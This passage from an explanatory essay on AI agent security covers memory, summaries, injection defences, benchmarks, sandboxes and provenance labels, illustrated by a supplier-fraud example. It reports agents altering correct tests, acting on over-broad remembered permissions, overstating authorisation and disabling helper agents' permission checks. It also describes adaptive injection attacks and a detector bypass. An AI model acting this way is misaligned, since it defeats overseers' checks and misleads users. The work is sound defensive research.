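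In a separate comparison, a better summariser raised the share of outputs that kept some wording about verification from 59% to 98%, but two monitors still approved 43–48% of risky actions. The summaries often stated the authorisation first and put the caveat at the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims worked for some models, but made Llama-3.1-8B refuse nearly all the safe requests, even those with verified authorisation.

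Most of these models are small or old by late 2026 standards, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. The same mechanism could still affect the supplier's note. The agent might write "new account, not yet confirmed by phone" in March, and a later consolidation might shorten this to "new account". Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim, so that it doesn't depend on how each model rewords a sentence.

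### Permissions that outgrow their occasion

A note can name the right source and still carry too much authority. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied notes from harmless conversations in which the user had given permission, but only for a small task. The tasks were 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother asking, and the agent finished the task and wrote a note.

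The researchers loaded the notes into new sessions with 300 simulated high-stakes tasks. Each task contained a problem that the agent could discover by inspecting the situation or running an optional check. They counted an action as unsafe if the agent went ahead without asking the user or running the check the task called for. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. When the models had their own notes, the rate rose to 66–81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the set of tasks.

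In an example close to the supplier case, a user told Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results without checking, and the agent saved a note that the user did not want to confirm actions. In a later session, the user asked it to apply a month-end payment configuration, which would send about $1.2 million to an unverified outside account. The agent applied the configuration in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten runs without it.

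Liang and colleagues consider a note too broad if it covers any situation that the original permission did not. A model rated 599 notes on a five-level scale and judged 93.0% of them to be broader than the user's instruction, by an average of about two levels.

However, narrower wording did not reliably prevent harm. Notes rated in the lower part of the scale led to unsafe actions 79.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the broadest. Even raw transcripts, which preserve the speaker and the occasion, raised the unsafe-action rate to 10–60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The agents generalised when they read their memories as well as when they wrote them.

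The same thing happened with working habits. After ten legitimate repairs of outdated software tests, Sonnet 5's notes led it to alter correct tests in 82.3% of cases so that they no longer detected a real defect. Without memory, it did this in 3.2% of cases.

Newer models were less affected in some tests. On the tasks where the agent should have asked the user, Claude Fable 5 acted unsafely about 5% of the time with notes. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose this failure, so the rates do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use. The results still show that an origin label alone is too coarse. If the clerk once said "no need to check with me" while the agent was tidying a folder, the label "clerk" would be correct, but the permission would not cover a supplier's new bank account.

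### Permissions that nobody gave

Agents can also lose track of their permissions within a single long task. When the conversation no longer fits in the model's input, many agents write a handoff summary, drop most of the history and continue from the summary. Chu (2026) compared such summaries with a ledger of what each agent was allowed to do in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*

The main held-out tests used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Two AI readers confirmed false approvals in 0.1% and 1.3% of the models' summaries, and unsupported restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4%. These rates are probably underestimates, because the readers only saw summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged. Chu also cites OpenAI reports of training runs in which monitors flagged summaries containing instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. The rates for two models were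 2.15% and 0.27%.

Most of the 42 false approvals in the held-out tasks started with a real approval or comment. Eighteen followed an approval that somebody had later withdrawn. In one case, a manager approved renaming a folder and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the summary kept only the approval and a condition about timing. Another 21 followed a comment from a person with no right to approve the action, such as a remark that changes to scheduled jobs did not need approval.

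To test whether these sentences affected behaviour, Chu restored each task to the moment of the summary, replaced the false approval with neutral filler and ran the agent again. Across two sets of tests, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Replacing other sentences had no such effect. Chu decided to combine the two sets after seeing the results. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs, which was not statistically significant.

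The evidence on invented restrictions is weaker. In the planned test, removing them did not significantly reduce unnecessary requests for confirmation, and a later positive result depended heavily on a few tasks. Chu had more success preventing them. The system prompt had said that some actions need approval, and Chu changed it to say that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need it. This cut unsupported restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks but did not significantly change the number of unauthorised actions.

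In the two combined sets, agents that continued from the full history took no unauthorised actions in 120 runs. The history still contained the withdrawals and showed who had made each comment. In the supplier case, the clerk might approve the new account in the morning and withdraw the approval after a phone call that afternoon. An agent that continued from a summary containing only the approval could then pay the criminal and report that the clerk had agreed.

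## What do deployed agents rely on today, and does it tie power to source?

A mistaken note or summary does no harm if something else stops the payment it leads to. Companies that sell agents rely on several defences to stop such payments. The table shows what each depends on and what enforces it.

| Defence | What the limit depends on | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | The role label on the text | The model's training |
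| Injection detector | The content of incoming text | Software, following the detector's verdict |
| Action classifier | The risk of the proposed tool call | Software, following the classifier's verdict |
| Confirmation prompt | The type of action and the user's answer | Software, which waits for the answer |
| Sandbox | The files and directories open to the agent | Software |
| Connection limit | The site or server at the other end | Software |
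| Account permissions | The login that the agent uses | The bank or other service |

None of these limits depends on which outside party supplied a piece of text. The instruction hierarchy comes closest, but it gives the same "tool" label to a stranger's email, the supplier's invoice and the firm's own accounts.

### Ranking text by role

The instruction hierarchy ranks the roles in a prompt, and developers train models to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. The idea goes back to a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, use the ranking

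system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool,

where ≻ means "outranks". If I(C) is the set of instructions in a context C, the model should obey

Active(C) = {i ∈ I(C) : no j ∈ I(C) both outranks i and conflicts with i}.

An instruction of the lowest rank therefore stays active unless a higher-ranked one conflicts with it. Agents need this freedom because users often want them to act on what they read. In an example from Kariyappa and Suh, an outsider's email asks when a company will release its next model. If the user asked for a summary of the inbox, the email is only something to report. If the user asked the agent to answer emails, the same message implies an instruction to share the date. That instruction conflicts with a system prompt that forbids sharing project details with outsiders, so the agent should not follow it.

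The supplier's note causes trouble because it barely conflicts with the clerk's request. The clerk asks the agent to pay whatever is due, and the note supplies the account number, which the clerk left open. Kariyappa and Suh count an action as a conflict if it goes beyond what a higher-ranked party authorised, so an ideal model might recognise that the clerk never approved a new payee. But it would have to infer this from a very short request, and the ranking would not show that the account number came from the supplier.

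Models also break the hierarchy when the conflict is plain. Kariyappa and Suh divide the model's job into three stages: identifying the relevant instructions, deciding which one takes priority, and producing a response that follows the decision. They tested models on items in which a user's message contradicts an earlier system instruction, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges inserted between the two. Each distance used 541 items about rules such as word counts and 1,860 about protecting secrets or refusing access. When a model disobeyed, another model read its written reasoning to find the first stage that had failed.

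The three models they tested failed in different ways:

- Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly chose the wrong instruction when the two were close together. On the formatting rules, it increasingly overlooked the system instruction as the distance grew.
- Gemma-4-31B-IT disobeyed less often overall, but it too began to overlook the system instruction at longer distances.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed at the last stage on the items about secrets. It reasoned correctly and then gave a response that broke the rule.

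In one failure at the last stage, the system prompt contained an access code and an instruction never to reveal it. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system instructions. The model wrote in its reasoning that the code must not appear, then included it in the pseudocode.

In a smaller test, Gemma could recognize that a user's message conflicted with the system prompt and still follow the user. The system prompt told it to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. Gemma obeyed the system prompt 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. When the researchers asked it directly whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it answered almost perfectly however many exchanges were inserted.

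Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two monitors that run on the same model as the agent. The input monitor looks for conflicts while the agent starts its answer. If it finds one, the harness discards the answer, adds a warning and starts again. The output monitor reviews a finished draft and sends it back for correction if the draft breaks a higher-ranked rule. On the formatting rules, the output monitor cut disobedience by 81–99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3.

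The monitors helped less when an attacking model could see each response and try again, up to eight times. On GPT-5.3, the input monitor reduced successful attacks by 45% and the output monitor by 30%. The input monitor had flagged almost all the attacks that still succeeded, so the models did not follow the system prompt even when explicitly warned. In most of these tests, a user's message conflicted with a system instruction. A remembered note that conflicts with no other instruction is a harder case.

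### Detecting injected text and risky actions

An injection detector examines text for signs of a hidden instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes detectors, called probes, that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. A second layer is a classifier that checks the agent's output and blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Auto mode, the default permission setting in Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, uses both layers. The company argues that an attacker has to defeat each one independently.

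Both layers enforce their verdicts from outside the model, which makes them firmer than training alone, but neither bases its verdict on what the source of the text was entitled to cause. In March, a detector would check a polite notice of new bank details, which is ordinary business correspondence. Five weeks later, the action classifier would check a payment to a known supplier for goods the firm had ordered. A classifier with access to past payments might flag the unfamiliar account but, like A-MemGuard, might also block genuine changes of bank.

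### Attacks designed for the defence

Developers often test such defences on a fixed set of old attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt to them. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

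All the attacks repeatedly tried a text and used the result to improve the next attempt. One used reinforcement learning to train a model to write better attacks. Another used a genetic algorithm that kept the most promising texts and had a model vary them. A third used the target model's gradients to choose words. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants. They didn't tightly limit computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much an attack would need.

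Some defences rely on the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting marks certain text with special delimiters and tells the model how to treat it, while prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but the genetic search succeeded more than 95% of the time. A common attack presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. Repeating the user's request does not help against this, because the attack appears to serve that request.

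Training the model to resist known attacks worked no better. Meta SecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of agent tasks, but the genetic search raised it to 96%. StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions apart from data, failed in every case the team tried. Many of the successful attacks on trained models imitated the style of a system prompt, exploiting the weakness that Ye and colleagues measured.

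Four of the 12 defences were detectors like the ones described above. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The attacker could see each detector's verdict and confidence score, which a real attacker might not be able to see. Many of the successful texts were not obviously malicious. One type described a harmful action as routine record-keeping under a company policy, and a detector that blocked such text would also block a lot of legitimate office writing. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem, although Nasr and colleagues still consider them useful against unsophisticated attackers.

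MELON, another of the 12, is unusual because it tests whose text caused an action. It runs the agent once with the user's request, then again with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If a tool call appears in both runs, the outside text probably caused it, since the user's request was absent the second time. The search bypassed MELON in 76% of cases without using information about how it worked. With full information, the attack succeeded 95% of the time by including an instruction to behave harmlessly if the agent's task was to summarise.

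MELON would miss the supplier's note even without such a trick. The note only changes the payee of a payment the clerk requested, so an agent asked only for a summary would make no payment, and no tool call would appear in both runs.

The human participants found successful attacks in every scenario. On a subset that allowed a comparison, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and the humans collectively in 100%. The rates can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because the researchers tested them on different tasks and models. Many of those models are now old, but the study is still a good reason to ask how any later score was obtained.

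### What the newest scores measure

Resistance to prompt injection has improved a great deal since then. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from the security company Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, at least one of ten succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If each attempt had been an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would have been

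1 − 0.953^10 ≈ 38% and 1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 99%.

The gap suggests that nearly every attack failed on some tasks, while attacks on others succeeded quickly. An average rate can therefore hide a few tasks on which an attacker nearly always succeeds.

The latest figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker launched in December 2026. It draws its attacks from public competitions and keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, failing 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind. Open-weight models did much worse. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A firm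 that runs its own agent on an open model may therefore start with far less protection.

Scores depend heavily on the set of attacks. In August 2026, The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A month later, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model in its card. By then, the reported set had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the testing arrangements had changed. On the larger set, Fable 5.1 failed 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 1.0% within 15.

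Even a 0.1% success rate matters when attacks cost almost nothing to send. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to 1,000 inboxes. If that rate held for all of them, the attacker could expect about one success.

The same card reports tests with stronger or more specialised attackers. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1. The safeguards were the injection probes in the first three tests and all of auto mode in the last.

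| Test | Successful attempts without safeguards | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

In the coding and screen tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker had trained on the same scenarios and made 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, because a real attacker would know the target less well and would risk detection by trying so often. Even so, a detector that stops most attempts can leave most scenarios open to a persistent attacker. The probes blocked more than three-quarters of the stronger attacker's otherwise successful attempts, but that attacker broke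 36 of the 40 scenarios at least once.

The perfect browser result is weaker evidence than it looks because Anthropic reused attacks that professional testers had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. The attackers had no chance to adapt to auto mode, which is the shortcoming that Nasr and colleagues criticised. With only 110 scenarios, zero successes are also statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios.

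Most of the coding failures came from an interaction between safeguards. When a separate classifier flags a request as possibly involving dangerous cybersecurity work, the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. Against the stronger attacker, about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests went to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came from those requests, and none came from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Zvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the newer Fable 5.2 still falls back to Opus 4.8 when necessary. A customer who chooses a model for its resistance to attacks may therefore have part of the work done by a different model with different resistance.

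Attack success also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor's benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks even on Gemini 4 Carbon.

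All these tests measure whether an agent follows an instruction hidden in something it reads during a task. They provide little evidence about an agent that acts on its own note weeks later, because by then the text may no longer look like an instruction from outside. A low injection score also does not mean that a model is careful about claims of permission. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards) was the company's most resistant model on Gray Swan's benchmark but accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

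The organisations closest to prompt injection do not describe it as solved. The Space Lab says Anthropic has repeatedly called it an active security problem. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance compares the most effective attacks to social engineering and advises developers to limit the damage when manipulation succeeds. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes the same view. Their advice puts more weight on limits that hold whatever the model does.

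### Limits that hold whatever the model decides

A confirmation prompt is the simplest such limit. The harness pauses before certain tool calls, shows the user the proposed action and continues only if the user agrees. Whether it pauses normally depends on the type of action. For example, a firm might require confirmation for every payment but let the agent read emails without asking.

In the supplier case, the clerk might see a request to approve £8,000 to a familiar supplier, with an account number underneath. The amount matches the invoice, and the firm did order the goods. Unless the harness shows where the account number came from, the clerk can't tell from the screen that it came from an unchecked email. The clerk has the authority to approve the payment but, without that information, no reason to phone and check. Frequent approval requests also make people pay less attention to what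 they approve.

A sandbox limits what the agent's programs can reach. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code, which restricts the files and directories the agent can use and the network connections it can make. The surrounding infrastructure enforces both restrictions, so they do not depend on the model following a written instruction. Within these limits, the agent can work without asking for approval at every step.

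Anthropic goes further in its documentation for managed agents, stating that the model's behaviour is not a security control. The company's Siren evaluation, which Exame also reports, shows the risk of relying on that behaviour. Anthropic gave six Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where useful resources were off limits but within reach. Mythos 5 misused such resources in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series in between 0.6% and 1.6%. Stating the rules clearly reduced the number of attempts. The conditions were artificial and lacked the released products' protections, so the rates do not predict everyday behaviour, but a working sandbox would have blocked the misuse even when a model attempted it.

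Software limits work only while the agent can't switch them off. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started helper agents with their permission checks disabled. Together with cases in which it worked around safety classifiers, these made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. In each case, the model was trying to finish the user's task.

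A sandbox sets the same limits for every piece of text inside it. If the clerk's agent may open a directory of supplier records, an email can influence what it does there as much as the clerk can. This is still ambient authority, but within a smaller area. The sandbox helps a great deal against an email that tries to make the agent upload the firm's payroll to an unknown server, because it blocks the connection. It does nothing about the new bank account, because the agent needs to contact the bank to do its job.

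Limits on which sites an agent can reach have the same gap. According to Exame, permission to connect to a destination covers the whole destination, not only the operation the firm had in mind. If the agent may use the bank's website, the connection rule allows payments to both the old account and the new one.

Browsers already separate sites by origin, which is a site's address together with its protocol and port. In principle, a browser agent could use this separation to tie power to source. While the agent was acting on text from one site, the harness could let it take actions only on that site. A malicious review on a shopping page could then affect what the agent did in the shop but not in the user's email. This would be closer to origin-bound authority than an ordinary list of permitted sites, which applies equally to all text in the session. But the harness would have to track which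 site each piece of text came from, including text the agent had copied into a note. It would also need a different rule for email, where a single site displays messages from thousands of senders.

Account permissions set the outermost limit. The bank might cap the agent's login at £10,000 a day or require a second person to approve new payees. A rule about new payees would catch the supplier's change, whatever the agent's memory contained. Many businesses already use such rules for human staff, and they are worth keeping for agents. They work here because somebody anticipated this particular fraud and the bank could recognise it from the payment alone. Most tools agents use, such as calendars and document stores, have no comparable check. Research designs such as CaMeL restrict tool calls more systematically than these products.

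### How products load their memories

The defences above treat a remembered note according to where the harness puts it. Anthropic's memory tool returns stored files as tool results, which ranks them at the bottom of the instruction hierarchy. Other products, or other parts of the same product, load memories into places the model has learned to trust more.

In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler describes MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code that Cisco disclosed and that a fix now blocks. It let attacker-controlled content reach the agent's persistent memory and other places that held trusted instructions, where it could influence later sessions. Habler warns that a single poisoned memory could also spread to other users and to the helper agents that a main agent starts.

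His recommendations include keeping system instructions separate from anything a user or outsider can change, recording where each memory came from, giving memories expiry dates and isolating suspect ones quickly. He also suggests scanning memories whenever one agent passes them to another. A scan could catch crude attacks, but it would check only the text of the supplier's note, so the result would be the same as with the detectors. A record of where the note came from would be more useful if something acted on it.

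Codex CLI seems to give memories an even higher position. According to Vaughan's *Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, a small model first extracts facts and recaps from the logs of past sessions, and a second agent then merges these into a main memory file and a shorter summary. At the start of each new session, the harness inserts up to 5,000 tokens of the summary into the developer instructions. By Vaughan's account, a claim from a tool result looks the same in this memory as a claim from the user.

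If this is right, the instruction hierarchy would work against the user. Codex ranks developer text above user text. Suppose the clerk's agent did the same, and the clerk asked it to pay the supplier's usual account while the memory summary gave the new one. A model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would favour the summary, unless it had other instructions to treat memories with caution. The content of the supplier's email would have entered the system at the lowest rank and come back in the summary with a higher rank than the clerk's request. Training the model to follow the hierarchy better would therefore make the wrong payment more likely.

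Vaughan writes independently of OpenAI, and the post needs some caution. The only memory system to avoid upgrades in Zhan and colleagues' tests had omitted every claim, but Vaughan describes it as stamping each memory with its source. The description of Codex can be checked because it names the files and the function involved, though OpenAI may have changed the design since.

The same post relays an experiment by Cerruti, Okamoto and Kaplan Erol on how agents treat permissions in their own memory. In one case, a manager lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches from a vendor, then specifies that this excludes refreshments for receptions. A purchasing record lists the vendor under both headings. When the agent consolidates its memory, it combines the two and records a permission to buy refreshments that no one gave. Across the study, once such a false permission was in memory, the agents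 that carried out later requests acted on it in 98.6% of matched trials. No attacker was involved, so there was no injection for a detector to find.

Vaughan suggests that Codex users list the agent's permissions in the project's instruction file, along with a rule that memories may not extend them. This list is more text in the model's prompt, so the rule works only when the model follows it. A program can also check the agent's attempted memory writes and block suspicious ones, although Vaughan notes that it cannot intercept the second phase, when memories are merged.

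The firmest option is to switch off memory writing in any session that handles untrusted material. Software enforces this setting, which takes account of where text comes from only by dividing sessions into trusted and untrusted. It has the same drawback as Das and colleagues' rule of storing nothing after the agent has read the inbox.

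## What would binding authority to origin require?

Most limits in today's products ignore who supplied a piece of text. To hold the supplier's email to what the supplier is entitled to cause, the harness would have to do five things:

1. Label each incoming text according to the channel it arrived through, never according to what it says.
2. Store the label where the model cannot change it.
3. Apply the same limits to everything derived from the text.
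4. Check the labels at an action gate, outside the model, before every consequential tool call.
5. Let a party with the right to do so raise a text's authority.

Without a way to raise authority, the agent would be safe from the criminal's email but could never use a genuine change of bank details. A gap anywhere else could let the criminal's account number reach the payment.

### Labels from the channel

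If the harness took its labels from the text, an attacker could write them. An email could claim that the accounts department had already confirmed the change, or imitate the clerk's style. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a memory design, therefore gives every sentence of an outside document the lowest level of authority, even one written to sound like the user. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* proposes a design in which the phrase "user-confirmed" in a note adds no authority unless the platform recorded a confirmation.

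The channel also has to prove its identity. Louck suggests several ways for a trusted tool to do this, such as signing its responses, and makes every guarantee conditional on correct labels. The tests in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* illustrate the effect of errors. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmation records, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Removing 20% of the source records let no attack through, because the design treats a missing record as untrusted, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions still worked.

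A correct label can still imply too much authority. *MemLineage* puts the output of audited tools in a middle tier because a signature can prove which tool sent a text but not who influenced its contents. When an inbox tool returns a message, for example, the harness can verify that it came from the firm's mail server, but a stranger may have written it. The label therefore has to name the sender's mailbox, not the mail server.

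### Labels the model cannot edit

A model that can rewrite a memory's trust label can delete the label or raise the trust level by mistake. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* splits each stored memory into two parts. The model writes the text, and the platform fills in the source, trust level and history of changes from its event log.

The researchers also tested incomplete versions of this design on 30 synthetic attacks. In one version, the notes named their sources in ordinary prose, and nothing outside the model enforced those labels. Attacks succeeded 97% of the time with notes written by Qwen2.5-3B and 100% with notes by Llama3-8B. Both models are small, but a better model would still be writing its own labels. Another version searched finished notes for signs of their origin. It did no better than having no defence, because consolidation had already removed those signs. A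 gate with no reliable source records stopped every attack, but it also stopped every purchase that the user had confirmed.

### Inheriting the lowest authority

*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026), a design for protecting agent memory that nobody has yet built, traces the rule for derived text to a 1977 report by Kenneth Biba. Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's integrity level, and whatever it writes afterwards has that lower level too.

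Biba's rule needs a way to combine labels, and Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model supplies one. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) explains that any two labels in a lattice have a join, written ⊔, the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both. For example, the join of "high integrity" and "low integrity" is "low integrity".

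A lattice does not have to rank every label above or below every other, which suits a firm that deals with many outside parties. If each label stands for a set of permitted actions, the join is the overlap between the sets:

A(o₁ ⊔ o₂) = A(o₁) ∩ A(o₂).

Suppose a supplier's message is allowed to trigger a payment to the account on file, and a courier's message is allowed to change a delivery time. Neither party outranks the other, and a sentence that draws on both messages is not allowed to trigger either action.

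*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* applies the rule to each claim in a note separately. If supp(q) is the set of sources that support claim q, then

auth(q) ≤ min {auth(o) : o ∈ supp(q)}.

A claim therefore has at most the authority of its least trusted support, unless the platform has recorded an approval for that particular use. The design ranks sources in the order

unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user confirmed < system.

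Suppose the clerk told the agent in March to pay this supplier within 14 days, and the agent combined that instruction with the email in one note: "Pay this supplier within 14 days, to the new account." The clerk's message counts as user history and the email as external. The results are:

- For the 14-day term, min {user history} = user history.
- For the new account, min {external} = external.
- For the whole sentence treated as one claim, min {user history, external} = external.

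The agent may read the account number, mention it and ask the clerk about it. It is not allowed to pay the account, because this design requires support at the "user confirmed" level for payments.

Repeating an instruction does not raise its authority, since the minimum of three external sources is still external. *SAFE-Mem* includes a proof that an attacker gains nothing by planting more copies. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, count sources by tracing each record back to the records it came from, so five summaries of one email have a single root. They warn that a missing link hides a shared source, and that separate roots may still depend on each other. For example, two emails from the same attacker would have two roots.

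Tools need a similar rule, because the harness usually can't track what happens inside them. Louck's design gives a tool's output the lowest trust level of anything passed into that call. But this rule could miss an account number that the agent had copied into the firm's accounting software, because a later lookup passes in only the supplier's name, which is trusted. The software would have to store the trust label with the number, or the firm would have to stop treating the software as a trusted source of bank details.

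The calculation also assumes that somebody knows which sources support a claim. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* uses explicit links where it can and otherwise matches details such as account numbers. *SAFE-Mem* instead gives a claim the lowest authority of anything in the model's context when the model extracted it. The clerk's 14-day term would then fall to the email's level if the email was in context at the time. Hu and colleagues count the model itself as an input with the lowest authority, because injected text can steer what it writes. Every note the model writes therefore needs the owner's approval before it can justify an action.

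### When everything becomes untrusted

These strict versions exist because a language model mixes its inputs. As DAPLab's *GIF* (2026), a project page from Columbia University, points out, any token in the input can influence any token in the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, concludes that for now the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs. If C is everything the model has read and ℓ(c) is the label of one item, the output y has the label

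ℓ(y) = ⨆ ℓ(c), for all c in C.

The result is label creep. The clerk's agent reads one outside email, so its next message is untrusted. That message becomes part of the conversation, which the agent saves as a note, and the note makes the next session untrusted. After a few weeks almost every memory has the lowest label, so the labels no longer distinguish a criminal's account number from the clerk's own instructions. The gate then either blocks all payments or requires the clerk to confirm each one.

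There are three main ways to decide what a label should cover. The table applies them to the £8,000 payment, assuming that the agent has recalled the March note and that the firm's own order record supplies the amount.

| Tracking method | What determines the payment's label | Payment to the account on file | Payment to the new account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole context | Everything the model has read | Blocked | Blocked |
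| Per value | The sources of the payee and the amount, and of any condition that led to the payment | Allowed if no untrusted text affected the decision to pay | Blocked |
| Influence-based | The texts that the model needed in order to propose the payment | Allowed if the model would propose it without the note | Blocked if the test finds that the note mattered |

Whole-context tracking is the simplest approach, and Das and colleagues use a form of it when they mark sessions as tainted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the paper on Fides, describes a version with one label for the whole conversation, which each new message can only make more restrictive. The paper calls this sound, meaning that it never marks tainted output as clean, but possibly too conservative.

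Per-value tracking follows individual pieces of data. In *SPA* (2026), the agent's plan is a small program, and a verifier goes through it step by step with a label for each variable. For a step s that uses variables x₁ to xₙ, the label is

λ(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ).

The term pc, short for program counter, is the label of the conditions that led to the step. Suppose the plan is to pay today if the supplier writes in an email that the matter is urgent. Even if the payee and the amount come from the firm's own records, whether the payment happens depends on the email, so pc carries the email's label.

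Including pc brings back some of the label creep. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agent programs, warns that without pc, the guarantee is weakest where an attacker can use control in place of data. If an email could determine which of the firm's 50 approved payees was paid, it could misdirect the money without supplying an account number.

Hu and colleagues accept part of this risk. Their gate checks where each sensitive argument came from but not why the model made the call, because they think no label can capture the model's reasoning. A payee the gate cannot trace gets the lowest authority. They are stricter about standing permissions, such as permission to pay the rent each month, which apply only if no untrusted text has entered the context.

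Per-value tracking works best when ordinary software moves the values. Once a model has read several sources and written a new paragraph, the software can't tell which source each phrase came from. The whole paragraph has to take the lowest label among those sources, unless there is a way to estimate which ones influenced it.

### Estimating which inputs mattered

Siddiqui and colleagues test whether the model could have done without the untrusted text. The model first produces an answer y to a prompt x using a set of documents C. The system then takes out the untrusted documents, which leaves a smaller set C′, and measures how well the model still predicts the same answer. If U is the score for that prediction, the untrusted documents count as unnecessary when

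U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance chosen in advance. If the answer passes, the system throws it away, runs the model again on C′ alone and returns the new answer with the better label.

The second run keeps the method safe even when the estimate is wrong. An attacker may cause the test to classify a document as unnecessary, but the system then returns an answer from a run that did not include the document. In the supplier case, a payment to the new account would be very unlikely without the March note, so the payment would keep the untrusted label. If the test wrongly classified the note as unnecessary, the second run might pay the account on file or ask the clerk for the details, but it would not have the new account number.

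The method reduced label creep in small tests on Llama 2 models. In 20 conversations where the untrusted document was redundant or irrelevant, it restored the trusted label in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. It did worse on questions about pairs of news articles. Of the 647 cases where a better label was possible, it found one in about 57% with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one.

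Origin-bound authority could require too much computation. With only two labels, trusted and untrusted, the method needs little more than one extra test and a second run. If a firm gives each supplier its own label, the method has many more combinations to try, and in the worst case the number grows exponentially with the number of documents. An attacker can also add distracting text that stops the label from improving, which would leave the agent safe but less useful.

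Siddiqui and colleagues see it as a benefit that their method trusts an answer once a trusted source repeats what an untrusted page says, since the page is then no longer necessary. That is reasonable when an IT administrator has checked the page, but it would be a mistake if the trusted source were accounting software that had merely stored the number from the email. The method therefore still depends on correct labels for its inputs.

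*GIF* (2026), the paper behind the DAPLab project, measures a passage's degree of influence on a model's output. The method slightly alters the model's internal representation of the passage and measures the change in the probabilities of different outputs. Someone must then decide how much influence is too much, which is hard when a few digits can redirect £8,000.

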